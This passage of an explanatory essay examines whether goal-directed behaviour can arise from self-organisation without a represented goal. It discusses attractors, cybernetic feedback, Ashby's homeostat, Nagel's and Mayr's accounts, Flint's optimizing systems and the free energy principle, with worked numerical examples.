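# Can goal-directed behaviour emerge from self-organisation without a represented goal?

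## The question and the terms it needs

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that reaches or keeps an end from varied starting points and after disturbance. People usually have the end in mind, as when someone who wants milk walks to where it is. But many systems that nobody credits with thoughts behave in a similar way. Bacteria move towards higher concentrations of food, wounds close, and tadpoles grow into frogs. Some of these systems are self-organising, meaning that their order arises from interactions among their parts and not from an outside controller. Since the 1940s, philosophers, biologists and researchers in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines) have argued about whether goal-directed behaviour can arise in a system that contains no description of the end, and whether such a system has a goal or only looks to an observer as if it had one.

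A marble released at the rim of a bowl rolls down, overshoots a few times and settles at the bottom. A thermostat with its dial at 20 degrees switches the heating on when the house cools and off when it warms, which keeps the temperature near 20. A person sets out to buy milk, finds roadworks in her usual street, takes another street and arrives at the shop. Most people would probably say that the person has a goal and the marble doesn't, and hesitate over the thermostat. It is harder to say where the goal is. The shop is only a building and exerts no pull on her, and the lowest point of the bowl is just part of the bowl. The 20 degrees might be in the dial, in the mind of the householder who set it, or nowhere in particular.

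### States, attractors and probabilities

Much of the later argument is mathematical, but a few terms cover most of it. The **state** of a system is the set of all the quantities that affect what it does next. For the marble, these are its position and velocity. The **state space** is the set of all states the system could be in. If temperature is the only quantity of interest, the state space of a house is a line of temperatures. As the system changes, its state traces a path through this space, called a **trajectory**.

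An **attractor** is a set of states that a system moves towards from a surrounding region of states. The marble's resting state at the bottom of the bowl is a single-state attractor. An attractor can also be a cycle, as when the pendulum of a wound clock returns to its usual swing after a small push.

A **random fluctuation** is a change of state for which a model gives only probabilities, such as the jolts to the marble when lorries pass the house. A marble under constant jolting never settles for good, but one can still ask how often it is in each part of the bowl. A **stationary density** is the probability distribution over a system's states that its dynamics leave unchanged. Imagine a thousand jolted bowls, with 800 marbles near the centre, 190 on the slopes and 10 at the rim. If every marble has moved an hour later and the counts are still about the same, those proportions are stationary.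 (Strictly, a density is for positions that vary smoothly; the three zones are a simplification.)

**Surprisal** is the negative logarithm of a probability, −ln p, and does not imply any feeling of surprise. A marble near the centre, where p = 0.8, has a surprisal of about 0.22, while one at the rim, where p = 0.01, has a surprisal of about 4.6. States of low surprisal are the ones the system often occupies.

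A **Bayesian belief** is a probability distribution over something unobserved, which changes with each observation according to Bayes' rule:

p(h | o) = p(o | h) p(h) / p(o)

Here h is a hypothesis and o is an observation. Suppose the walker thinks the shop is as likely to be open as shut, and that its lights are on nine times in ten when it is open and one time in ten when it is shut. If she sees the lights on, her belief that the shop is open should rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

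The **divergence** between two distributions measures how much they differ. The usual version is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p), which is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. If q is the walker's new belief (0.9 open, 0.1 shut) and p is her old one (0.5 and 0.5), the divergence is about 0.37. If the two are swapped, it is about 0.51. Because the order matters, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

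Finally, a **policy** is a rule giving the probability of each action for each history of inputs and actions. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on, with probability one, if the last reading is below the dial setting, and off otherwise. A policy need not include a goal. In principle, one could write the walker's policy as an enormous table of sights and steps, with no entry for what she wants.

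### Persistence and plasticity

Persistence and plasticity recur in the philosophical literature as marks of goal-directed behaviour. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance. Plasticity is the tendency to reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. A student who stops to greet a friend and then carries on to the lecture hall shows persistence. She also shows plasticity if she gets there from the dining hall as well as from her dormitory. Lee and McShea (2020) give this example in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, where they quantify both marks.

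Their measure of persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves a thing makes, G the number that take it nearer the goal, and R the share that would do so by chance. Random wandering scores zero and a beeline scores one. For plasticity they plot the length of the path against the starting distance from the goal, fit a straight line and take Q = 1/S, where S is the slope. If each extra metre of starting distance adds one metre of path, Q is 1; if it adds four, Q is 0.25.

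Lee and McShea tried the measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a narrow channel with an attractive chemical at one end. These bacteria swim straight, tumble into a random new direction and swim again, and their runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Over most of the channel their persistence was about 0.04, or 52 moves in the right direction out of every 100, compared with 50 by chance. So a very slight bias can produce a textbook case of goal-seeking.

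The marble scores far higher, and in a bowl of syrup, where it would slide down without overshooting, it would score close to 1 on both measures. Critics of purely behavioural definitions have long complained that such definitions are too broad in this way, and the ball in a bowl is their standard example. Nagel, the philosopher of science who did most to establish the two marks, ruled the ball out because it has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to one another. He also added a condition he called orthogonality to exclude anything that follows from a simple physical law, though Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this condition somewhat obscure. The biologist Ernst Mayr excluded the ball because only natural laws govern it, not an internal program.

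Other accounts define goal-directedness more broadly. McShea proposed a "field theory" some years before he and Lee devised their measures, which do not depend on it. In this theory, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that steers it back whenever it strays, as a chemical gradient steers a bacterium. Aeon's *A new field theory reveals the hidden forces that guide us* extends the theory to falling rocks. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) adopts the same theory and holds that goal-directedness does not require intentionality, meaning a mental state directed at the goal.

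Lee and McShea set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with at least two partly independent components. That seems the right way to use the two marks, which describe what a system does and let us compare systems. But we cannot conclude from a high score alone that the marble has a goal.

### A test for explicit representation

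If behaviour does not settle the matter, one can look inside the system. In 1977 Nagel distinguished three views of what makes a process goal-directed, which differ on where the goal is. On the intentional view, it is in the mind of an agent who represents what she wants. On the program view, which was Mayr's, it is in a set of instructions that evolved and are encoded mainly in DNA. On the system-property view, which Nagel held, goal-directedness belongs to the organisation of the whole system, so the goal has no single location.

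Explicit representation needs a sharper definition than any of these views supplies. A system explicitly represents a goal if it has a separable part that stands for the end, if it uses that part in producing its behaviour, and if altering the part redirects the behaviour. All three conditions are necessary. The marble does not meet them, even though denting the bowl changes where it comes to rest. The dent is itself the new resting place, not a representation of it, and the slopes around it guide the marble there directly, without a separate part of the system that specifies where the marble should end up.

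A thermostat represents its goal, at least on an undemanding reading of "stands for". If someone turns the dial from 20 to 23, the house warms to 23 with no change to the boiler, wiring or sensor. The dial setting is separable, the device compares it with the sensor reading, and changing it changes where the temperature settles. One could object that the dial stands for a temperature only because the manufacturer printed numbers round it. The difficulty is plainer in a cheaper thermostat, whose metal strip bends as it warms and breaks the circuit at 20 degrees, a point the factory fixed permanently through the strip's shape. It is much less clear that any separable part of this device stands for 20 degrees. The temperature record of the house cannot settle the question, because the house behaves exactly as it would with the dial set to 20.

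Everyone expects the person to represent her goal. If she remembers on the way that she needs stamps and not milk, she turns towards the post office, and only her goal has changed, not her legs or her knowledge of the town. Lee and McShea credit the philosopher Israel Scheffler with an argument that something inside her must stand for the goal. People search for things that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail, and no signal from the Grail can be steering them. The same holds for a walk to a shop that closed last year. The argument bears mainly on accounts that locate a goal in feedback from a real target. It does not show what form the inner state takes, which remains a question for psychology. For other animals the matter is still disputed, and Okasha describes researchers in that dispute as reserving "goal-directed" for behaviour that results from a mental representation of a goal.

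Development is a harder case than any of the three. Mayr thought that the program guiding a process encodes its goal. Nagel saw no useful sense in which a tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire to be a frog or a belief about being one. He also objected that the knee reflex is programmed but does not seem goal-directed, and that observers judge a process goal-directed without seeing its program. Okasha rejects the last point because how people recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. But even if Mayr is right that a program guides the tadpole, instructions for a series of steps need not contain a part that stands for the result, just as a cake recipe need not include a picture of the cake. A tadpole could therefore follow a program and still fail the test.

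### What "goals emerge" can mean

The claim that goals emerge from self-organisation has at least three readings, and disputes about it often slide from one to another.

On the *behavioural* reading, the interactions of the parts produce persistence and plasticity. This is a claim about trajectories, and experiments can check it. On the *descriptive* reading, one can derive a goal-based description that fits the behaviour from the dynamics. On the *ownership* reading, the system has a goal of its own, so reaching it is a success for the system itself and not just an outcome of interest to an observer.

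One can consistently accept the first two readings and deny the last. The marble in syrup returns to the bottom after every push, which satisfies the behavioural reading. Its motion also always lowers its height, so the description "it seeks the lowest point" follows from the physics and correctly predicts where the marble will stop. But the marble has no stake in getting there. If it lodges in a dent halfway down, the description has failed, but the marble is no worse off. The thermostat explicitly represents an end, yet on the natural view that end is still the householder's. Whether a system explicitly represents an end and whether that end is its own are therefore separate questions, and inferring either from the other requires further argument.

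Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, complain that writers on biology use "goal-directed" and "having a goal" interchangeably, and so build one explanation of the behaviour into its definition. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets have no receptor for injury. They respond to a repeating sequence of three amino acids in collagen, a protein that a damaged vessel exposes. Nothing in this process resembles a belief or a desire, yet a clot can form at the wrong time and block an artery, or fail to form and let the patient bleed. Hill and colleagues regard this possibility of mistake as integral to goal-directedness, whether or not the system has a goal. Their behavioural reading therefore requires more than persistence and plasticity, and it would exclude the marble. An opponent can reply that the clot is a mistake only relative to the organism's survival,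 and ask why survival should be the standard.

Self-maintenance is one answer to the question of what makes a goal a system's own. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as transient attractors in an organism's sensing and moving, and ground the norms that apply to them in the way an autonomous system keeps itself going. An attractor alone does not make a goal the organism's own, since a marble rolling in a bowl has one too, so the account relies on self-maintenance to do this.

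Okasha poses the choice more sceptically. Statements that attribute goals to organisms may be literally true, or people may be projecting goals onto nature. If people are projecting, the habit could be a bias that science should drop or a useful way of thinking that science should keep. Someone who keeps it because it is useful accepts the descriptive reading but not the ownership one. This position is close to that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats belief and desire as tools of prediction.

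### From teleology to teleonomy

Biologists also wanted to describe ends without making further commitments, because teleology, or explanation by ends or purposes, had a bad reputation by the middle of the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists Mayr's reasons for this suspicion. Teleological talk seemed to assume a special life force and to let future outcomes cause present events, both of which would conflict with mechanistic explanation. It also seemed to attribute minds to things that have none.

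In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed calling end-directed systems "teleonomic". According to Hennig's (2011) reconstruction in *Teleonomy*, he meant that one can describe a process as directed towards an end without claiming that the end causes it. A biologist may report that a bird's movements tend towards a finished nest and investigate the causes later. Hennig thinks this distinction between describing and explaining is sound, but that Pittendrigh unfairly blamed Aristotle for treating ends as causes that push things along. The distinction is also useful in practice, because if a description includes a particular explanation, anyone who gives up the explanation has to redescribe the phenomenon.

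Hennig found that the psychologist Floyd Allport had already used "teleonomic" in 1937 to describe people by the purposes they *seem* to be trying to carry out, without assuming that some inner trait makes them do it.

Teleonomy in this sense covers goals but not functions, although the older word covered both. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. When a behaviour has both, they can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of plankton that rise and sink through the day to keep the light around them constant. Steady light is the goal, in the sense that experimenters can move the plankton with lamps. The function, meaning the benefit that explains why the habit evolved, is probably something that varies with light, and Okasha suggests it is avoiding predators.

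Pittendrigh had used "teleonomic" to describe goal-directedness without explaining it. Mayr redefined a teleonomic process as one that owes its direction to a program, which put an explanation back into the definition. He rejected the rival analysis from cybernetics, which defined purpose by negative feedback. In his view, feedback makes a goal-directed process more precise, but a program has to start it.

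## Goals as attractors

The simplest proposal is that a goal is an attractor, whether or not any part of the system represents it. An attractor's **basin of attraction** is the set of starting points from which the system reaches it. The Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) gives the simple example of a swinging pendulum, which ends at its lowest point wherever it starts.

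### Purpose as negative feedback

The proposal owes much to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered only how an object's output relates to its input, not what the object is made of. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, and purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed at a final condition in which the object has a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because its orderly movement leads to no particular final condition.

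Negative feedback guides the torpedo. The gap between its present course and the target controls its rudder, and each correction makes the gap smaller. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to a wartime attempt by Wiener and Bigelow to build a device to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of errors and their correction.

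Feedback can also make a machine overcorrect, so that each swing is wider than the last and it misses the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

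The feedback account also avoids the old objection that teleology makes later events cause earlier ones, because the signals that steer the torpedo reach it before it turns. But it requires a goal that exists and can send signals.

### Ashby's homeostat

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described goal-seeking in terms of stability, without requiring an external object. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he called a system stable within a region of states if no path that starts in the region leaves it. A pendulum pushed to the right, for example, develops a force to the left, and vice versa. Ashby wrote that a medieval scientist would have said the pendulum "seeks the centre", and he was content to call the behaviour of any stable system goal-seeking, provided nobody read any metaphysics into the phrase.

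He also argued that stability belongs to a whole system, not to any of its parts. In a gas thermostat, warmth swells a capsule, which moves a lever, which turns a tap that changes the flame. If any one of these links is reversed, the device overheats the room when it should cool it. Joining two systems can also produce a stable whole from unstable parts or an unstable whole from stable ones. This supports Nagel's view that a goal need not have a single location.

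The thermostat's designer still has to get the links right. Ashby wanted to know how a system could become stable without anyone arranging it, and in 1948 he finished a machine, the homeostat, that could. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its magnet's angle from the centre. This current pushed their magnets, and their currents in turn pushed its magnet. Every connection had a direction and a strength. With some combinations of these settings, all four magnets returned to the centre after a push, while with others a small push grew as it went round the circuit until the magnets swung far from the centre.

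In each unit, a stepping switch with 25 positions controlled some of the settings. Ashby took the values for these positions from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. A switch did nothing while its magnet stayed near the centre. When the magnet swung out by about 45 degrees, a relay closed and the switch began to step at regular intervals until the magnet came back.

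Ashby tested a single unit by reversing one of its connections by hand. The magnet ran past the limit, the switch moved on one place, and the new value happened to restore stability. He reversed the connection again, and three positions failed before the fourth worked. In another test, with three units running, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The magnets ran past their limits, the switches moved on, and the machine settled. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

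The fibre test is the best evidence that no part of the homeostat stored the stable arrangement, because Ashby could not have built in an answer to a problem he had not foreseen. The switches held random values, with nothing to mark the good ones, and whether a value was good depended on the other switches and on what Ashby had done to the connections. The relay does not represent the magnets' resting place either. If it closed at 20 degrees instead of 45, rewiring would begin sooner, but the magnets would still settle at the centre. The homeostat therefore fails the test for explicit representation, although it corrects faults that a thermostat could not.

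Ashby called such a system ultrastable and compared it with an autopilot. An ordinary autopilot recovers from gusts, which change the plane's state, but if its connection to the ailerons is reversed, it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable autopilot would make the roll worse only until its switches began to step, so it would also recover from the reversal, which changes the rule by which one state follows another. Ashby (1947) had shown that a system with a variable that jumps between fixed values will seem to reorganise itself spontaneously, as the magnets would to someone who did not watch the switches.

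Ashby thought that animals adapt in this way. His first example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal studied by the zoologist Herbert Jennings. When Jennings let grains of dye drift into its mouth, *Stentor* bent aside. If the grains kept coming, it briefly reversed the current of water, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam off. This behaviour resembles the homeostat's, but Ashby had to assume that *Stentor* contains something like the switches. Jennings also reported that the first two reactions usually came in the same order, which fits a fixed repertoire at least as well as a random search.

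The homeostat did depend on one outside decision, Ashby's choice of which deviations would count as too large. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, makes a similar objection to cybernetic accounts, arguing that they model organisms on artefacts, whose purposes come from a maker or user, and so leave out the agent to whom the goal belongs. This objection concerns who owns the goal and does not dispute the claim about behaviour.

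### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) generalizes the attractor proposal. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set (the basin) to a much smaller set (the target), and keeps doing so when disturbed. The definition applies to the whole system, without dividing it into an optimizer and an object it acts on.

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system in Flint's sense. The basin contains every position in the valley, and the target is the lowest point. The ball still reaches the target if someone moves it or changes its speed, but not if they turn it into a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a wall across the slope, the robot lifts the ball over it. The target is the same, but the system withstands more kinds of disturbance. Flint considers the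 difference between the two systems one of degree.

The living example is a tree in a sealed space 100 metres on each side, with good soil and air. The basin contains every arrangement of the atoms that includes a viable seed or tree. The target contains every arrangement with a full-grown tree, which is a vast number but a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the same atoms. Cutting off a branch changes which of these arrangements results, but the tree still becomes full-grown. Flint adds that even a tree cut at the base can sprout a new trunk. The DNA can't be singled out as the part that directs this growth, because every cell has a copy, and no copy does anything without the cell's machinery and the water and energy that the rest of the tree collects.

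The definition does exclude some things. If one moves a billiard ball while the others are still rolling, they all come to rest somewhere else. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does nothing to bring spilt water back. A satellite that receives a nudge stays in its new orbit. (Flint later lists a satellite among systems that settle into a repeating cycle, which is hard to square with this.)

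Flint also asks whether a microscopic change could give a system a different target, and calls this measure retargetability. Changing a few memory cells is enough to retarget the robot, but no microscopic change would work for the ball, and the tree would need the genes in all its cells altered at once. Retargetability is close to the test for explicit representation, since a system that is easy to retarget probably has some small part that specifies the target.

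### Six cases

| System | Where it settles | What it recovers from | What defeats it | Separate part that stands for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | The lowest point | Pushes within the bowl | A push over the rim | None |
| Pendulum | Hanging straight down | Pushes | A cut string | None |
| Cooling tea | Room temperature | Reheating or chilling | A change in the room's temperature | None |
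| House with a thermostat | Near the dial setting | Cold nights, open windows | A reversed connection | The dial, on an undemanding reading |
| Homeostat | Magnets at the centre | Pushes, reversed connections, a glass fibre | A broken relay | None |
| Developing embryo | The body form of its species | Some early damage | Severe or late damage | Disputed |

Under the attractor proposal, all six have goals. A wound clock has one too, because its pendulum returns to its usual swing. Rosenblueth and colleagues said that clocks have no purpose, and they would presumably have said the same of the marble, since whoever lifted it supplied the energy for its motion.

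If the tea's state is just its temperature, it passes easily, because one temperature is a small target in a wide range. If its state is the arrangement of all the molecules in the cup and the room, it does not pass. Tea and room are equally warm in nearly every arrangement with the same total energy, so the target is almost as large as the basin. Flint uses this reasoning to argue that the universe, as it runs down towards disorder, is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. But then whether the tea has a goal depends on which quantities we use to describe it, even though the tea is the same in either case.

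An embryo converges on a form rather than returning to one, since it has never been an adult. It can do so from more than one starting point. A human embryo that splits in its first days can produce two complete people. But convergence does not stop at the adult. Organisms age and die, and a dead rat settles at room temperature, as the tea does. Flint's tree, left in its sealed space for long enough, would end as a uniform gas. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or counting only what happens up to some time T. Neither seems unreasonable, but someone has to choose T, and the choice determines whether a human embryo is heading for birth, as it is over nine months, or for the same state as the tea, as it is over two hundred years.

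*Goal-directed systems and the good* (Bedau) raises in passing a related problem about faulty systems. A thermostat whose sensor sits too close to a radiator may hold the house at 14 degrees when the dial is set to 20. It does this with persistence and plasticity, so 14 degrees is the attractor and, according to the proposal, the goal. Most people would say the thermostat was failing to reach its goal of 20 degrees.

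### Can one exclude the pendulum?

One response is to accept that pendulums have goals. Nagel thought this would make the concept useless, since it would then apply to nearly every process. This is less of a problem if goal-directedness comes in degrees. The essay *Defining optimization* classifies simple attractors as "boring optimization" and says people are interested in optimization that seems unusual or impressive. This describes our interests well enough, but if we used it to decide which systems have goals, a system would lose its goal once it stopped surprising us.

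Nagel relied instead on his orthogonality condition, which requires the variables controlling a goal-directed process to be independent: within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others. His example of a process that meets the condition was the regulation of water in mammals' blood, which stays at about 90 per cent water because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. No law of nature ties a given level of water in the blood to a given rate of kidney activity. A pendulum fails the condition because the bob's displacement determines the force that pulls it back.

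Bedau considers five readings of this condition and rejects them all. If it requires only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, since its length varies with the temperature. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel bob above a magnet passes. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the kidneys and muscles, which each respond to the blood and not to each other. And if the disturbing force must be independent of the restoring force, most real goal-directed systems fail, because they work by matching the restoring force to the disturbance.

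Nagel's last version allowed for this matching if the system's own structure produced it. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that swing outwards and reduce the flow of steam as an engine speeds up. When the governor is unhooked, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the weights. Bedau answers that a bowl has structure too, since nothing brings the marble back once the bowl is shattered.

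This answer seems too quick. One can disconnect a governor from its engine and leave both in working order, because one part registers the speed and another admits the steam. The bowl has no such connection, since the slope under the marble is what pushes it back. If goal-directedness required separate parts for registering a deviation and correcting it, the thermostat and the homeostat would qualify, but the marble, the pendulum and the tea would not. It is less clear whether an embryo would, since the same cells often do both. Nagel himself was not confident that a sharp line exists, and *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes him as leaving open whether the distinction always has an objective basis. He pointed out that physicists before Newton had regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed.

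The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock accept the broad class and use McShea's field theory to explain what its members share. A chemical gradient extends over the whole region in which a bacterium might stray, so it can guide the bacterium back wherever it strays, which accounts for persistence, and guide it from any starting point, which accounts for plasticity. A field is a physical cause that one can look for, whereas an attractor only describes where a system ends up. But a grain of sand in the same gradient would not move up it. The bacterium does so because it can sense the concentration and adjust its swimming, so at least half of the explanation lies inside the bacterium. The homeostat fits the theory only if the whole circuit counts as a field for each magnet, and then "field" means little more than the rest of the system.

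### Absent ends and rival ends

In 1959 Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties for the feedback account. One is that the goal may be absent. Suppose a cat crouches at an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. Rosenblueth and colleagues define a goal as a relation to another object and require signals from that object, but the cat is waiting for a mouse even though there is no mouse to send signals.

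A defender of attractors can reply that the goal is a state the system would reach in suitable conditions, not an object. The bottom of a bowl is still an attractor for a marble that starts outside its basin. Similarly, if there had been a mouse, the cat would have ended up with it from many starting positions. This reply accounts for the empty hole, but only by describing a cat in a kitchen with a mouse. The actual cat's path ends when it gets bored and leaves. The reply also doesn't help with impossible goals. For centuries people tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle with ruler and compass, which mathematicians later proved impossible. No state of the world contains such a construction, so none can be the attractor.

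A better reply puts the feedback inside the organism. Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. On this view, a difference between what the cat perceives and some internal reference value drives its behaviour, and no mouse is necessary. The circle-squarer might likewise go on until a drawing looked right. But anyone who gives this reply accepts much of Scheffler's claim that something inside the searcher must take the place of the missing object. That something need not be an explicit representation, since a reference value can be built into a mechanism, as it is in the cheap thermostat's metal strip. Ashby later went further, arguing jointly with Roger Conant that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

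The other difficulty Scheffler raises is that the same behaviour can fit many goals. If the cat catches a mouse beside the refrigerator, it has also reached the refrigerator, found the warmest spot in the kitchen and reduced the number of mice in the house. Each is a final condition in the required sense, and we cannot tell from the outcome which one the cat was after. *Defining optimization* considers the extreme case, in which one could claim that any system was optimizing for exactly what it did.

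Robustness answers the extreme version of the objection. If the billiard balls had been aiming at the exact positions where they stopped, they would have stopped there even after a nudge, and they don't. Robustness also suggests a way to handle the milder version, which is to separate the possible goals and see which one the behaviour follows. If the mouse runs into the hall and the cat goes after it, the refrigerator was not the cat's goal. Experimenters did much the same when they used lamps to move plankton about.

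Some goals are harder to tell apart. In the homeostat, a unit's current is zero exactly when its magnet is at the centre, so an observer cannot tell by pushing the magnet which of the two states the machine is seeking. Retuning the unit so that its current vanished at ten degrees should make the magnet settle there, but that would change the machine. The problem is harder with animals. Suppose a frog snaps at flies and also at pellets that someone flicks past it. The experiment shows that small moving specks trigger the snap, but only the flies feed the frog. Snapping at a pellet is a success if the frog's goal is to catch specks, but a mistake if its goal is to catch food. The frog's movements are the same under both descriptions, so some philosophers choose between them by considering what keeps the frog alive.

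## How the free energy principle derives goals from persistence

If we identify a frog's goal by asking what keeps it alive, we need a way to derive what an organism seeks from the fact that it persists. The free energy principle attempts to do this mathematically for anything that persists, not just organisms. It began as a theory of how brains work, and its main proponent, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, later extended it to cells and physical objects. Many biological theories try to explain what things must do in order to exist, whereas *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) starts from the assumption that things exist and works out what they must then do. It proposes that they will look as if they infer what lies outside them and act to stay in the states they prefer. If this is right, a system can seem to have preferences even though no part of it represents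 a goal.

### The argument and its premises

Friston and others have published several versions of the argument. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) attributes some of the confusion about it to dense expositions. Most versions go roughly as follows.

1. The whole system, meaning the thing of interest together with its surroundings, changes according to a fixed rule plus random fluctuations.
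2. The system has a stationary density, so some of its states are typical and others are rare. (Some versions use the probabilities of whole trajectories instead.)
3. The thing has a Markov blanket. This is a set of boundary states that, once known, make its internal states statistically independent of the states outside it.
4. For each state of the blanket there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. A map links the two, so we can treat the internal state as encoding a Bayesian belief about what is outside.
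5. Therefore the thing changes, at least on average, as it would if it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy.

The formula for variational free energy is

F = −ln p(b) + D(q(η) ‖ p(η | b))

where b is the state of the blanket, η (eta) is the external state, q is the belief we attribute to the thing, and p(η | b) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. The first term is the surprisal of the blanket state, and the second is the divergence of the attributed belief from the correct one. Since a divergence is never negative, F is never less than the surprisal, and it equals the surprisal when the belief is correct.

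The walker on her way to buy milk thinks the shop is as likely to be open as shut. She then sees its lights on, which she expected with probability 0.5, so the surprisal is 0.69. If she keeps her old belief, its divergence from the correct belief (0.9 open, 0.1 shut) is 0.51, and F is 1.20. If she updates correctly, the divergence drops to zero and F falls to 0.69. No further change of belief can lower F, because the surprisal depends only on what she has seen. To lower the surprisal, she would have to do something that led to a more probable observation. Changing the belief corresponds to perception, and changing the observation to action.

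The same quantity has another form:

F = D(q(η) ‖ p(η)) − E[ln p(b | η)]

where E is the average under the belief q. The first term measures how far the belief has moved from the old one, and the second measures how badly it accounts for the observation. For the walker's updated belief these are 0.368 and 0.325, which add up to 0.693 as before. Statisticians use this form because they can often calculate it when they cannot calculate the surprisal directly.

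### One equation, two descriptions

The premise about a stationary density already allows us to talk of preferences, before blankets or beliefs come into the argument. Suppose that x is the temperature of a cup of tea in a room at 20 degrees, where draughts warm and cool it at random. Or suppose that x is the temperature of a house with its dial at 20, whose heating and cooling work harder the further x is from the setting. The same equation can describe both:

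dx = −k(x − m) dt + √(2D) dW

Here dx is the change in temperature over a short time dt, m is 20, k is the strength of the pull towards m, and dW stands for the random jolts, whose strength is D. (This D is a number, not the divergence.) Let k be 0.5 and D be 0.25, with time in hours.

The stationary density is then a bell curve centred on 20 with variance D/k, which is 0.5. The temperature is within about 1.4 degrees of 20 for 95 per cent of the time. The surprisal of a temperature x exceeds the surprisal of 20 by (x − m)² divided by twice the variance, which here is (x − 20)². So 22 degrees is 4 nats more surprising than 20, where a nat is the unit of surprisal for natural logarithms. The density at 22 is therefore e⁻⁴, or about one fifty-fifth, of the density at 20.

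The **drift**, the part of the motion that is not random, is −k(x − m). At 22 degrees it is −0.5 × 2, or a fall of one degree an hour. We can get the same number from the stationary density. The slope of ln p at 22 is −4, and multiplying by D gives −1 again. This works at every temperature, because

−k(x − m) = D × d(ln p)/dx

The left side of the equation describes relaxation: the tea's temperature returns to 20 degrees at a rate proportional to its difference from 20. The right side describes movement towards more probable temperatures. If we call the probable temperatures "preferred", then the tea prefers 20 degrees and acts on that preference. Because the two sides are equal, no measurement of the temperature could tell us which description is correct.

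In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) say that one can view the stationary density as a set of "prior preferences" that a system looks as if it tries to bring about, and they regard the result as a naturalised account of purpose. But the strength of these preferences changes with the disturbances the system faces. If the draughts become twice as strong, D rises to 0.5 and the variance to 1, and 22 degrees is only 2 nats more surprising than 20. By this measure, the house's preference for 20 is now half as strong, even though its heating works exactly as before. A householder who wants 20 degrees does not want it less on a windy day. The equation also does not show whether m is a setting on a dial or the temperature of the room, so it cannot settle whether any part of the system represents the goal.

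When a system has more than one quantity, its drift can have a part that one quantity alone cannot show. A marble might circle the bowl at a constant height, for example, without moving towards more probable states or away from them. Mathematicians call such motion **solenoidal**. The general formula is

f = (Q − Γ) ∇(−ln p)

where f is the drift, ∇ gives the direction in which surprisal rises fastest, Γ (gamma) measures the strength of the fluctuations, and Q produces the circulation. The circulating part matters for living things, whose heartbeats and daily rhythms go round without settling.

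Biehl, Pollock and Kanai point out in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) that physicists derived this formula for fluctuations that follow a bell curve and have no memory, and that Q and Γ are constant only in special cases. Ramstead and colleagues, who are proponents of the principle, partly deal with this by letting both quantities vary from state to state and adding a correction term. A stationary density is harder to justify, because the probabilities of an organism's states change as it grows and ages. One can treat them as constant over a short enough period, but choosing the period raises the same problem as Flint's time limit for the tree. Ramstead and colleagues accept that requiring a stationary density narrows the principle, and say that researchers still disagree about how much.

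### Does a boundary give a Markov blanket?

The blanket consists of sensory states, which can respond directly to external states but not internal ones, and active states, which can respond directly to internal states but not external ones. In a single-celled organism, the sensory states might be those of the cell's surface and the active states those of the protein filaments that move the cell. For a visual area of the brain, the blanket might consist of retinal activity and eye position, so it need not be a physical skin.

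There are two ways to define such a boundary, and much of the technical dispute is about the difference. Under the causal definition, the inside and the outside affect each other only through the blanket. Under the statistical definition, the internal state gives no further information about the external state once we know the state of the blanket. We would expect a cell to meet the causal condition, but the argument also depends on the statistical one.

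Two systems that affect each other only through a boundary may still be correlated once the boundary's present state is known. For example, two flats might affect each other only through a heating pipe in the wall between them. If the pipe was hot an hour ago and is cold now, the flats may both still be warm. Someone who knows only that the pipe is cold now can learn something about one flat by measuring the other, because the pipe's present temperature doesn't show whether it was hot earlier.

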